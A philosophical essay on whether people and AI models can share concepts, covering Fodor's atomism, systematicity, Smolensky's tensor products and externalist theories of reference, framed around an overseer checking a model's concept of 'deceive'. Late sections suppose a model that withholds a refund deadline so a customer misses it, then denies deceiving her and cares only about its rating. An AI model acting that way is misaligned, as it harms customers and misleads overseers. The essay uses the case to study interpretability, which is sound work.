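Fodor uses "share" to mean that two people have tokens of literally the same type. He thinks he shares the concept "food" with Aristotle and the concept "triangle" with Einstein, however much more Einstein knew about geometry. If a theory implies otherwise, he takes that as a strong reason to doubt the theory. Psychology depends on shared concepts, because "thirsty people seek water" can only be true of many people if many people have the concept "water".

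Fodor accepts Quine's point that evidence bears on whole theories. Someone with the right background beliefs can detect a cat from the slightest sign, and someone else might fail to recognise a cat in perfect light and still have the concept. So he is a holist about how people find out that something is a cat, but an atomist about what makes their concept apply to cats. He explains why it applies to them by a causal link between the concept and cats.

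A causal link with Venus can't distinguish the concept "the morning star" from "the evening star", which the theory-role account distinguishes by their roles. Fodor instead treats a concept as a mental representation together with a content. The two concepts have the same content but different representations, and the representations differ because of what each causes in the mind. He contrasts such representations with a diagram of a triangle. A person can use one diagram to think about triangles, equilateral triangles or closed figures in general, so the diagram alone doesn't determine what she is thinking. If what a representation causes in the mind makes it the representation it is, she can use it in only one way.

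*Informational Atomism Versus Inferential Role Semantics in Jerry Fodor's Concepts* (Molder, 1999) objects that Fodor's account still leaves out the cognitive significance of concepts, meaning the difference they make to someone's thinking. Fodor's answer also creates a problem for his own requirement that people share concepts. If a representation's causal role helps determine which concept someone has, two people share a concept only if their representations have the same role in some respect. Fodor would have to say which respects matter, and he criticises other theories for failing to answer much the same question.

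### Definitions and learning

If word-sized concepts had definitions, we could explain how people learn them. A child who has "brown" and "cow" can assemble "brown cow", and perhaps she assembles "deceive" from "cause", "false" and "belief" in the same way. According to Fodor, every version of the theory that thinking is computation on representations implies that people don't learn the concepts they build the others from. If "doorknob" and "carburettor" have no parts, they would seem to be innate, which hardly anyone believes. Fodor replied that experience with doorknobs can give someone the concept without her building it from others. This is possible, but psychologists would still have to explain how it happens.

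On the other hand, definitions that work are hard to find. Suppose a buyer already believes, wrongly, that a car's brakes are new. The seller notices her mistake and steers her away from the mechanic who would correct it. He seems to deceive her, but he doesn't cause her to form a false belief, because she already had it. We could change the definition to "cause someone to form or keep a false belief", but that would include a seller who shares her mistake and sincerely reassures her, so the definition must also require an intention to mislead. Other cases may require further changes. "Deceive" may still have a definition, or it could have parts that don't add up to a full one. But a dictionary entry doesn't show that people think of false beliefs whenever they think of deceiving.

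### The argument from systematicity

The best-known argument that thoughts have parts comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). In it, Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units that pass activity to each other through connections of varying strength. They asked what such a network would have to be like to explain why people who can think one thought can also think certain others.

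They compare two ways of learning a language. A tourist who memorises a phrase book might learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say "Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat". Native speakers are never like this. Nobody who speaks English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Vocabulary is different, since someone can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". What Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity is the connection between being able to understand some sentences and being able to understand others with related structures. They argue that thought has it too:

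1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Thinking either thought requires having a representation of it.
3. The best explanation of step 1 is that the two representations have the same parts in different arrangements.
4. So the representations that carry thoughts have constituents.

This argument assumes only that nobody's mind consists of, say, seventy-four unrelated thoughts. Connectionists could deny that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect the same of animals. They would bet that an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger, though they admit that this is an empirical question.

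Step 3 depends on there being no better explanation. One alternative is that experience of the world makes minds systematic, but Fodor points out that the world is much less systematic than thought, because John may love Mary without Mary loving John. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that people's minds become systematic when they learn language. Fodor objects that a mind that could think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John, or the reverse, couldn't learn a language that expresses both thoughts. This objection is weaker against an artificial network trained gradually on text, since the network need not be able to represent what a sentence expresses before training begins. But we would still have to explain what it is about the trained network's internal states that makes the ability to represent one thought come with the ability to represent the other.

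Fodor and Pylyshyn also show why some ways of labelling a network's states don't solve the problem. Suppose a network represents "Ana deceived Ben" with three features, "Ana-as-deceiver", "deceived" and "Ben-as-victim", none of which has any parts. "Ana-as-deceiver" is then no more closely related to "Ana-as-victim" than to "has a handle". The network could have "Ana-as-deceiver" without "Ana-as-victim", and so be unable to represent "Ben deceived Ana". Researchers can miss this gap because the names they give both features contain "Ana", even if nothing in the network corresponds to that shared part.

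According to *Systematicity redux*, this leaves connectionists with a dilemma. If their networks can't explain systematicity, connectionism fails as a theory of the mind. If the networks explain it by implementing sentence-like representations, connectionism only describes the machinery for a language of thought and isn't an alternative to it. Neither position settles whether the concept "deceive" has parts, because all the examples involve whole thoughts.

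### Whether inferential roles can combine

Fodor and Ernest Lepore used the condition that wholes get their contents from their parts to argue against the theory-role account. People who hear that something is a pet fish can typically infer that it weighs less than three ounces. They can't infer this from "it's a pet", since many pets are dogs, or from "it's a fish", since tuna are fish. Combining what follows from "pet" with what follows from "fish" doesn't help either. The argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is short:

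1. Meanings are compositional, so the meaning of "pet fish" depends on the meanings of "pet" and "fish" and how they combine.
2. Inferential roles are not compositional.
3. So meanings are not inferential roles.

Block replies that the role of "pet" includes the inference from "it's a pet" to "it weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish". Together with "it's a fish", this implies that it weighs less than three ounces, so the roles do combine. Holists count every inference as part of a concept's role, so a critic who excludes this one because it doesn't seem to be part of what "pet" means is assuming that holism is false. Block concludes that the argument gives no independent reason to reject holism.

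Block is right about this, but his reply makes roles less useful for explaining how people understand new phrases. Suppose a woman learns for the first time that people keep fish as pets, and that these fish are small. On Block's view, the role that "pet" has for her changes. The meaning of "pet" was supposed to explain how she understands "pet fish", but part of that meaning now comes from what she learned about pet fish. She would also understand "pet walrus" immediately, without having learned anything about pet walruses. A holist can plausibly say that she relies on what she already infers about pets and about walruses, but then her knowledge about pet fish isn't needed to explain how words combine into phrases.

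A molecularist can answer Fodor and Lepore more simply by denying that the inference about weight is part of the meaning of "pet fish". The inference would instead reflect a belief about which fish people keep. The inferences that are part of the meaning, such as "it lives in water" and "someone keeps it", could come from "fish" and "pet". The molecularist needs a principled way to tell which inferences belong to the meaning, but Quine's challenge already required one, so the pet fish argument adds little to the case against molecularism.

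The philosopher Robert Brandom accepts that inferential roles aren't compositional, but denies that they have to be. On his view, the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of simpler ones, including some that aren't parts of it. For example, the meaning of "pet fish" might depend partly on the meanings of "bowl" and "ounce". A speaker who knows the meanings at one level of complexity could then work out the meanings at the next, and this might be enough to explain systematicity and how people learn languages. Fodor and Lepore need to show that our language must be compositional, and it isn't enough to show that a compositional language would be easier to learn, though it could well be.

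The argument is stronger against prototypes, because a goldfish is a typical pet fish but isn't a typical pet or a typical fish. A summary of typical pets has no obvious place for Block's conditional about fish. Defenders of inferential roles still need to explain how those roles combine, and atomists currently have more to offer here. The philosopher Jason Stanley argues that semantic theories that connect "dog" with the set of dogs have been far more productive than theories that connect it with inferences. Their success is a reason to prefer atomism, but not a decisive one, because a theory can use the set of dogs to work out when sentences are true without explaining how "dog" came to be connected with dogs. A speaker's inferences might be part of that explanation.

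### How a vector can have constituents

In their dilemma, Fodor and Pylyshyn assume that a network either has no constituents or contains something like sentences. Smolensky described another possibility in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). A network can represent each filler (a word, number or other item) and each slot with a vector, multiply the two vectors to bind the filler to its slot, and add up the results to form a tensor product representation.

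Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, explain why a plain sum of concept vectors won't do, using the sequence 2, 1, 7. We can work through their example with small vectors. Let the vectors for the three numbers be

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = (0, 1), \qquad f_7 = (1, 1).$$

If we represent the sequence by adding its items, we get

$$f_2 + f_1 + f_7 = (0,1) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2, 2).$$

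The sequence 2, 7, 1 also gives $(2, 2)$, because the order in which we add vectors doesn't change their sum. Longer vectors would have the same problem. So would a model that represents "Ana deceived Ben" and "Ben deceived Ana" each as the sum of one vector for Ana, one for Ben and one for "deceived". We could have a separate vector for every combination of an item and a slot, such as "1-in-second-place", but if we treat each of these as an atom, we have the same problem as with "Ana-as-deceiver".

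The tensor product builds the combinations in a uniform way. If item $i$ has the filler vector $f_i$ and occupies a slot with the vector $r_i$, the whole structure is

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i \otimes r_i .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that we multiply every number in the first vector by every number in the second. With a filler of two numbers and a slot of three, the result is a grid of two rows and three columns. Let the vectors for the first, second and third places be

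$$r_1 = (1, 0, 1), \qquad r_2 = (1, 1, 0), \qquad r_3 = (1, 1, 1).$$

For the sequence 2, 1, 7, we bind $f_2$ to the first place, $f_1$ to the second and $f_7$ to the third:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\1&0&1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0\\0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2&2&1\\2&1&2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For 2, 7, 1, we swap the last two fillers and get

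$$T' = \begin{pmatrix} 2&2&1\\2&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two results differ in only one number, but that is enough to distinguish the sequences. To recover the item in place $j$, we multiply the grid by an unbinding vector $u_j$. We choose $u_j$ so that $r_i \cdot u_j$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Every term in the sum then disappears except the one we want:

$$T u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i \,(r_i \cdot u_j) = f_j .$$

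Here $f_j$ means the filler in place $j$, whichever number that is. In our example, the unbinding vector for the second place is $u_2 = (1, 0, -1)$, since its products with $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are 0, 1 and 0. Applying it to each grid gives

$$T u_2 = (2 - 1,\; 2 - 2) = (1, 0) = f_1, \qquad T' u_2 = (2 - 1,\; 2 - 1) = (1, 1) = f_7 .$$

So the second item is 1 in one sequence and 7 in the other, as it should be.

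We can always find unbinding vectors if the slot vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If $r_3$ equaled $r_1 + r_2$, for example, then $f_7 \otimes r_3$ would equal $f_7 \otimes r_1 + f_7 \otimes r_2$, so we couldn't tell a 7 in the third place from a 7 in both the first and the second.

Smolensky's method works for sentences if we use words as fillers and positions such as subject, verb and object as slots. A filler can also be a tensor product, so a network could put all of "Ben deceived Carl" in the slot for what Ana believes. Each further level of nesting multiplies the number of values needed. A network could also represent "deceive" as a structure with slots for who causes the belief and who has it. The method is therefore compatible with both the view that "deceive" has parts and the view that it doesn't.

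Tensor products explain systematicity much as Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted. A network that forms "Ana deceived Ben" from vectors for Ana, Ben, "deceived" and three slots has all the vectors it needs for "Ben deceived Ana". Ana's vector is the same in both, but binding it to different slots can produce very different results. If the slots for subject and object are at right angles, Ana-as-subject and Ana-as-object are too, and a researcher who compared only those two directions would see no similarity. Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, argue that a brain that bound parts by multiplication couldn't achieve the compositionality of human thought. If they are right, tensor products can't fully explain how people combine concepts, though a model might still use them.

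### Whether the parts of a vector can cause anything

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that Smolensky's constituents aren't actually present. Their paper, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (reprinted 1991), takes its standard for being a constituent from written sentences. Nobody can write "Ana deceived Ben" without writing "Ana". By the same standard, a concept is a constituent of a thought only if it occurs whenever the thought does.

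The grid for 2, 1, 7 fails this test. It contains no zeros, so the vectors $(0, 1)$ for 2 and $(1, 0)$ for 1 appear nowhere in it. We can compute them from the grid, but that doesn't make them present in it. Fodor and McLaughlin argue that vectors that aren't present can't cause anything, and so can't explain why people who can think one thought can also think a related one. We can also write the grid as a sum of other grids in infinitely many ways, most of which don't correspond to anything that anyone would call a constituent.

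They add that systematicity has to follow from the design of the mind as a matter of law. A network could have the vectors for both thoughts available but have connections that produce only one of them. This objection is weaker, because sentence-like representations don't guarantee systematicity either. A program could store "Ana", "Ben" and "deceived" as separate symbols but have a rule against putting "Ben" first. To rule that out, Fodor has to assume that the mind's operations can put any name in any suitable slot. Smolensky is equally entitled to make that assumption about multiplying and adding vectors.

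Smolensky's answer to the main objection was that constituents can explain what a network does without being causes. The causes are activations and the connections between them. The constituents explain why those causes produce a sensible result. Suppose a network multiplies the grid $T$ by

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&2\\0&1&-1\\0&0&-1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad T M = \begin{pmatrix} 2&2&1\\2&1&1 \end{pmatrix} = T'.$$

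This single step turns 2, 1, 7 into 2, 7, 1. The network never extracts the vector for 1 or the vector for 7. It would also swap the last two items of any other three-item sequence that we encode with the same slots. Someone who knew only the nine numbers in $M$ could predict each result by arithmetic, but wouldn't see why they all come out as swaps. We can see why once we write $M$ in terms of the slots:

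$$M = u_1 \otimes r_1 + u_2 \otimes r_3 + u_3 \otimes r_2, \qquad u_1 = (1, -1, 0), \quad u_3 = (-1, 1, 1).$$

The matrix swaps the contents of the second and third places.

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor again denied that Smolensky's solution worked. Fodor's own conditions require concepts to act as causes and effects, which Smolensky's constituents don't do if only the whole vector is a cause. But something can help explain how a mechanism works without being a separate part of it. A hoop's centre of gravity lies in empty space, yet it helps explain how the hoop balances. Fodor could reply that only the hoop itself exerts any force. Smolensky could accept this and still claim to have explained systematicity, which was what Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked connectionists to do.

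### What evidence from a model would bear on the dispute

Zhang and McCoy found that tensor products fit the activations of several networks well, including those of large language models. Such a fit wouldn't settle the matter, because Fodor and McLaughlin deny that the fillers have any causal effect, even if someone could compute them from a vector.

An intervention would be more informative. Suppose a researcher finds a single vector that represents "Ana deceived Ben" and adds $(f_{\text{Carl}} - f_{\text{Ana}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}$, which replaces Ana with Carl and changes nothing else. The model might then answer that Carl deceived Ben and that Ben has reason to distrust Carl, while its answers about Ben's own honesty stay the same. The filler would then be a cause, on the common view that a cause is something whose alteration would alter the effect. Fodor and McLaughlin could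 reply that the researcher altered the whole vector, and that the whole vector caused the answers. If they insist that every cause must be a separate physical item, no result of this kind could change their minds. But if the model's answers stayed the same or became nonsense, that would still count against Smolensky, because the vector's constituents wouldn't explain the model's behaviour.

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a separate vector for each token of the text. A transformer processing "Ana deceived Ben" has one vector at "Ana" and another at "Ben", which resembles Fodor's picture more than a single grid does. However, in most of these models each layer can add information from earlier words to a token's vector, so the vector at "Ben" may come to include that Ana deceived him. For the concept of Ben to be a constituent in Fodor's sense, the model would need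 something that is the same whenever it represents Ben, whether he is the deceiver or the victim. A researcher could test for this by moving the apparent representation of Ben from one sentence to another and checking whether it has the same effects there.

Researchers could also test a model for gaps like those of a tourist with a phrase book. They could train it on text in which certain people only ever deceive others, then ask it about stories in which someone deceives those people. If the model failed with these people but succeeded with everyone else, it would lack the systematicity that both Fodor and Smolensky set out to explain. Success would fit either theory. The test must use concepts for which the order of the parts matters. Lovering and Pavlick turned several of Fodor's conditions into tests in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), but as they acknowledge, their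 complex concepts were conjunctions, such as "horizontal", "oval" and "fuzzy" together, for which order makes no difference.

To find out whether "deceive" itself has parts, a researcher would have to look inside its filler vector. She could check whether the vector contains "false belief" even when the model processes a simple sentence such as "deceiving is wrong", which gives it no particular reason to infer what anyone believes.

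## The view that sharing depends on reference and a common language

Many people who talk about elms and beeches can't tell them apart. Except for the names, they may believe exactly the same things about both trees, such as that they are large and lose their leaves in winter. If beliefs and inferences defined concepts, it would be hard to explain how these people have two concepts. But when one of them points at an elm and says "that's a beech", she says something false, so her word "beech" must apply only to beeches. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this example in the 1970s to argue that what a word refers to depends on more than what its speaker has in mind.

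Such examples led to the view that two thinkers share a concept if it refers to the same things for both of them, whatever they believe about those things. The view relies on externalism, the claim that facts outside a thinker help determine what her words and concepts refer to. If the view is correct, an overseer and a model might share the concept "deceive" even if they disagree about a great deal.

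### How surroundings and other people fix reference

Some of the outside facts concern a thinker's surroundings. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, "XYZ". Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had matching beliefs about what they called "water". But Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) explain in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that people on Earth were referring to H₂O and people on Twin Earth to XYZ, because each community's word traced back to the liquid on its own planet. Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Someone names a baby, and others pick up the name from each other, in a chain that can reach people who know almost nothing about the person the name refers to.

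On Putnam's account, reference also depends on other people. Someone who can't recognise a beech defers to experts, using "beech" for whatever they use it for. Tyler Burge applied the idea to thoughts as well as words. He described a man who has had arthritis for years and comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. We would naturally say that the man had a false belief about arthritis, which means he already had the concept. Burge then imagined the same man in a community that also uses "arthritis" for ailments outside the joints. There, his belief would have been true and about a different condition, even though nothing inside him had changed.

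"Deceive" is a harder case than "beech", because there is no obvious group of experts to defer to. Philosophers who study deception disagree about whether it requires an intention. Speakers could defer to common usage instead, but this may not settle the disputed cases. *Technohybridism* (2026) adds that if meaning depends on a community's practices, a technology that takes part in those practices can change them. What models write might then help change what the overseer's word "deceive" applies to.

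### Butlin's argument about chatbots

Butlin (2021), in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, asks whether a system that deals with the world only through text could have concepts like "skin", "red" and "rash". He compares GPT-3, a model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word, with a possible future chatbot that questions patients and recommends treatment. He concludes that GPT-3 lacks our concepts but that the chatbot could share them:

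1. To understand "I have a rash", a system needs a concept that refers to rashes.
2. A state inside the system can refer to rashes only if it has a function that concerns rashes, such as storing information about them.
3. The functions of a system's parts depend on what the whole system is for.
4. GPT-3 is for continuing texts in likely ways. That takes information about words, so GPT-3 represents the word "rash" but not rashes.
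5. The chatbot is for diagnosing patients. To do this well it would have to keep track of such things as a red patch on a patient's calf, so it would represent skin and rashes.
6. The chatbot would benefit from being able to recombine these representations, for example to go from a red calf and a swollen ankle to a swollen calf and a red ankle. If it could do so, they would be concepts.
7. The chatbot shares a language with its patients, so its concepts can refer to what theirs refer to.

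For the last step, Butlin describes three ways in which people acquire concepts from each other, and argues that each would work for chatbots. The first is deference, which he understands as a disposition to change one's use of a word to match expert use. A chatbot that called a drawing in marker pen a "tattoo" could accept a patient's correction. The second is to take for granted that a word and one's own concept are about the same thing. The third is to use other people's reports as a kind of instrument. Someone who can't recognise a curlew's call can keep track of curlews by listening to a friend who can, and a chatbot could keep track of headaches by listening to patients.

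Butlin thinks that never having had a headache would affect only a chatbot's conception of headaches, meaning the information it connects with the concept. People with very different conceptions can share a concept. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, became an author, and people who have never seen colours may still be able to understand "red".

Butlin separates the two systems by claiming that a state's content depends on its function and that GPT-3's function is purely linguistic. The common language doesn't separate them, because GPT-3 also learned its words from people. GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent of the questions in a trivia test correctly, but Butlin replies that it may have learned only which sentences are common, and that we should expect it to repeat common misconceptions. People can also use GPT-3 to find things out, but he thinks that only the purpose that shaped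 a system counts, just as a dictionary doesn't acquire the function of stopping doors when someone uses it as a doorstop.

Step 4 is the weakest, because representing something other than words may be the best way to predict words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) cites Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but there is evidence that it learned to represent the state of the board, which helps it predict legal moves. Similarly, a model might predict the end of a crime novel better if it kept track of who had deceived whom. Whether a particular model does this is an empirical question that can't be answered from its training objective alone.

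### How later processing can determine content

Butlin's second step belongs to a family of theories that Landau and Keren also draw on for their view that a state's content depends on its function. They trace these theories to the philosopher Ruth Millikan and recommend a recent version by Nicholas Shea. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the theories share three requirements. The state must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire. The system must use the state because it carries that information. Finally, a history of learning or selection must have given the state its function, which is what allows the state to be wrong. For example, certain neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges because natural selection favoured them for detecting edges. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

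This may solve a problem with the overseer's probe, which can't distinguish a representation of deception from a representation of something that usually accompanies it. Suppose a state in a bank's model is active both when a customer has been talking to a swindler and when a customer quotes from a novel about one. Through later layers, the state affects whether the model holds a payment, and training strengthened this connection because it prevented fraud. Holding the payment helps only if someone really is deceiving the customer, so the state represents deception and misfires on the novel. If later layers instead used the state only to make words like "swindler" more likely, it would be equally useful with the novel, and we would have no reason to call its activity there a mistake, so its content would be different even though its correlations were the same.

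The philosopher Donald Davidson's "Swampman" example is awkward for the view that content requires a history of selection or learning. Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a person. Swampman would behave just as the person does, but on this view his thoughts would not be about anything. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they could acquire it as he learned from success and failure. Shea's version of the view therefore suits language models better than one that requires biological evolution.

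### Assistants, images and tools

The systems that overseers deal with in 2025 and 2026 don't fall clearly on either side of Butlin's division. Companies usually train a model to predict text, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, and then train it further as an assistant. Many of these assistants can also take in images and use tools such as web browsers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the further training can supply the missing kind of function. When people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, the model's success depends on how the world is, so it acquires the function of producing true statements.

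However, people can rank answers only by what they believe to be true. If they reward convincing falsehoods along with truths, it is unclear whether the model's function is to be accurate or convincing. Training with tools can avoid this difficulty. For example, if developers reward a model for sending a refund to the right customer, and check this against the bank's records, its success doesn't depend on persuading anyone.

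Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a system's states to refer. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lives, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would learn far more about the world than it could from text, but like GPT-3, it would only be continuing records of other people's interactions with the world.

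Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to giving chatbots a special status. Suppose a language model is already so good at dialogue that training it as a chatbot changes none of its weights. The original and the chatbot are then identical, but on Butlin's view only the chatbot understands language. If people copied both, some of the copies would understand language and others wouldn't, although nobody could tell them apart by examining them. Søgaard finds this absurd. Those who think that content depends on history can reply that a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't a banknote. This reply is consistent, but it implies that an overseer can't always find out what a model's states represent by examining the model alone, and might also need to know how its developers trained it.

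Søgaard also argues that plain language models meet Butlin's conditions for acquiring concepts from other people, since the people who wrote their training text can serve as the experts. This may well be right, but Butlin excluded such models because of their function, which the point about experts doesn't address.

If function does matter, it seems better to ask about particular concepts than to divide systems into two kinds. A model that has learned to send refunds probably has states whose function concerns orders and payments, but that doesn't mean it has any whose function concerns deception. It would have such a state only if something in its training depended on whether someone was deceiving someone else, or on the model keeping track of this to do something else well.

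### Whether reference requires intentions

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models' words could refer to things, and their argument doesn't appeal to the models' functions. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read just one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". He has said something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone. Luke's sentence is about Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

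Like the sentence that Luke read, a language model's training text has a history that connects it to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore reject the argument that a model's words can't refer because the model receives only strings of symbols. They think that whether the words do refer depends mainly on whether models belong to a linguistic community in the relevant sense, and they leave that question open.

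In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that such a history isn't enough. They claim that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have these intentions. To support the first claim, they describe a woman named Sita who sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it's a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false, which suggests that her intention settled what "bat" meant. They extend the point to unambiguous words, because any string of letters could have had a different meaning if conventions were different, and a speaker has to pick out particular conventions.

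Hattiangadi and Schoubye use Kripke to answer the appeal to deference. On his account, someone who picks up a name has to intend to use it for the same person as the speaker she got it from. If she hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark, she isn't referring to the emperor. So deferring requires an intention and can't replace one. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this reply. They allow that reference may require an implicit intention to go along with one's community, of the kind a child can have without ever thinking about reference, and they leave open whether models have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that models lack even implicit intentions, and that a general intention to go along with the community wouldn't settle which kind of bat Sita meant.

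Hattiangadi and Schoubye's evidence about models is less convincing than their account of Sita. They point out that software splits text into tokens by how often strings of letters occur, not by what the strings mean, and that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The vector that enters a transformer's first layer is the same in both cases, but later layers add information from the surrounding words, so the activations at "bat" can differ between a story about a cave and a report on a baseball game. On their own account, Sita's implicit intention consists in her concept of the animal explaining why she says "bat". A researcher could look for a state in a model that explains its words in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object that vectors have infinitely many possible interpretations, but so do patterns of activity in Sita's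 brain. Use or history might determine which interpretation is right in both cases.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call for experiments on whether models can meet Putnam's and Kripke's conditions for deferring to people. An experimenter could correct a model's use of an unfamiliar word and see whether the correction affects its later reasoning as well as its choice of words, since it would not be enough for the model to say that it defers.

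Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, avoid the question about intentions by denying that reference requires them. They think philosophers have built human peculiarities into their theories of reference. They propose that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many men are called Muhammad, and if the boxer Muhammad Ali is the main source of what a model has learned in connection with the name, the model would refer to him even when telling another Muhammad his credit score.

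Søgaard objects that purely causal accounts are too permissive. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same causal connections to its training text as a much better model. This is a serious problem for the view that such connections are enough for having a concept, but not for the claim that the words refer. The words in a photocopied book about Peano refer to him, even though the photocopier has no concept of him. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself does, and address only the first question. The overseer needs an answer to the second, because she wants to know what the model's internal states are about.

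### Role inside, reference outside

Block's two-factor theory divides meaning into a narrow part, for role, and a wide part, for reference. On such a theory, people on Earth and Twin Earth use "water" with the same narrow meaning but different wide meanings. A patient and his doctor who draw different conclusions about arthritis use "arthritis" with different narrow meanings but the same wide meaning, since both refer to arthritis.

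According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and Lepore asked what connects narrow meaning to reference, and why something couldn't have the same narrow meaning as "water" but refer to the number four. Nobody thinks this is possible, but a theory that treats narrow meaning and reference as independent doesn't explain why not.

One reply is that the narrow part helps to determine the wide part. David Chalmers has developed a view of this kind, in which two people with the same internal features have the same "primary intension", roughly a rule that gives a referent for each environment a thinker might be in. If the rule for "water" is "the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers around here", it gives H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, and it could never give the number four. Luke's case shows that the rule can't just collect a thinker's beliefs, because the rule for "Peano"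 would then give Gödel. The rule would have to be more like "whoever the people I got this name from were talking about", which makes deference part of the concept's role.

Use-based theories suggest another reply. If later processing determines what a state represents, then part of the state's role fixes its reference. A state that guides drinking can't refer to the number four, because no fact about that number makes drinking succeed.

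On either reply, to refer to deception a model would need some, but perhaps not much, of the role that "deceive" has in human thinking. Burge's patient referred to arthritis even though he wrongly believed he had it in his thigh. A model might likewise refer to deception and believe that only false statements deceive. Suppose it tells a customer that she can get a refund, but leaves out that the deadline is tonight so that she will miss it. If the overseer asks whether it deceived the customer, the model may answer no. On the view that concepts depend on reference, the model has made a mistake about deception, and the overseer can correct it as the doctor corrected his patient.

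Even if the model agreed with her about every case, it could draw different conclusions from them. When she recognized a deception, she might conclude that someone should tell the customer the truth, while the model might conclude only that its answer would get a low rating.

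## Whether different beliefs mean different concepts

Suppose the model believes that only false statements deceive, so it denies that leaving out tonight's refund deadline deceived the customer. The overseer says it did. If every belief about deception helps define the concept, this one difference gives them different concepts, and they mean different things by "deceive". Both could then be right about whether the customer was deceived, and they wouldn't be disagreeing.

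Philosophers call this the instability objection to holism. Holists connect every concept to every other, so a difference in "deceive" would also make "customer" and "honest" differ. The overseer would then share no concepts with the model, or even with her colleagues, since any two people disagree about something.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other things that would become impossible, such as changing one's mind. If further training led the model to accept the overseer's view, the claim it accepted wouldn't be the one it had rejected, because the meaning of "deceive" would have changed. Reasoning to a new conclusion would fail for a similar reason. The conclusion would add a belief, and that would change the meanings of the words, so they would no longer mean what they did in the premises. People could understand each other only if they believed all the same things, and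 then they would have nothing to tell each other. Nor could anyone state a law such as "models that believe nobody will check their answers deceive more often", because no two models would share that belief.

Few holists, if any, simply accept all this. Two-factor theories like Block's explain disagreement by shared reference, but the roles still differ. Other holists have tried to show that the roles themselves can match, or nearly match.

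### Relevant beliefs and a community's beliefs

The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami replies that only some beliefs matter in any one conversation. People's beliefs about sugar vary widely, but when one person offers another sugar for her coffee, hardly any of them matter except that sugar is sweet and has a certain look and taste. The two people probably agree on that, so they mean the same by "sugar" in this conversation, even though their other beliefs about it differ. Likewise, if the overseer asks the model whether a seller with a forged invoice deceived the buyer, it doesn't matter what either of them thinks about omissions.

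But when she asks about the missing deadline, the belief they differ on is the relevant one. Bilgrami would leave whatever the parties dispute out of the meaning. They then share a concept, but it no longer helps to explain what they do. The model left out the deadline partly because it doesn't count omissions as deceptive, and the shared concept leaves open whether they are. The proposal also makes some mistakes impossible. If two people both believe that all sugar comes from sugarcane, "sugar" would have to be a correct answer when someone asks them for a product that comes from a single kind of plant, although sugar also comes from beet.

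Another reply draws on Robert Brandom's view that a word's meaning is fixed by the inferences a community endorses, rather than those an individual draws. The overseer and the model could then mean the same by "deceive" while drawing different inferences with it, as long as both belong to the community, and the model could be wrong by the community's standard. Anyone defending this reply would have to say where the community ends and whether the majority or the experts set its standard. Communities also change their beliefs. Experts learn something every day, and if each discovery changes every meaning, the overseer's instructions from last month contain none of the concepts she uses today.

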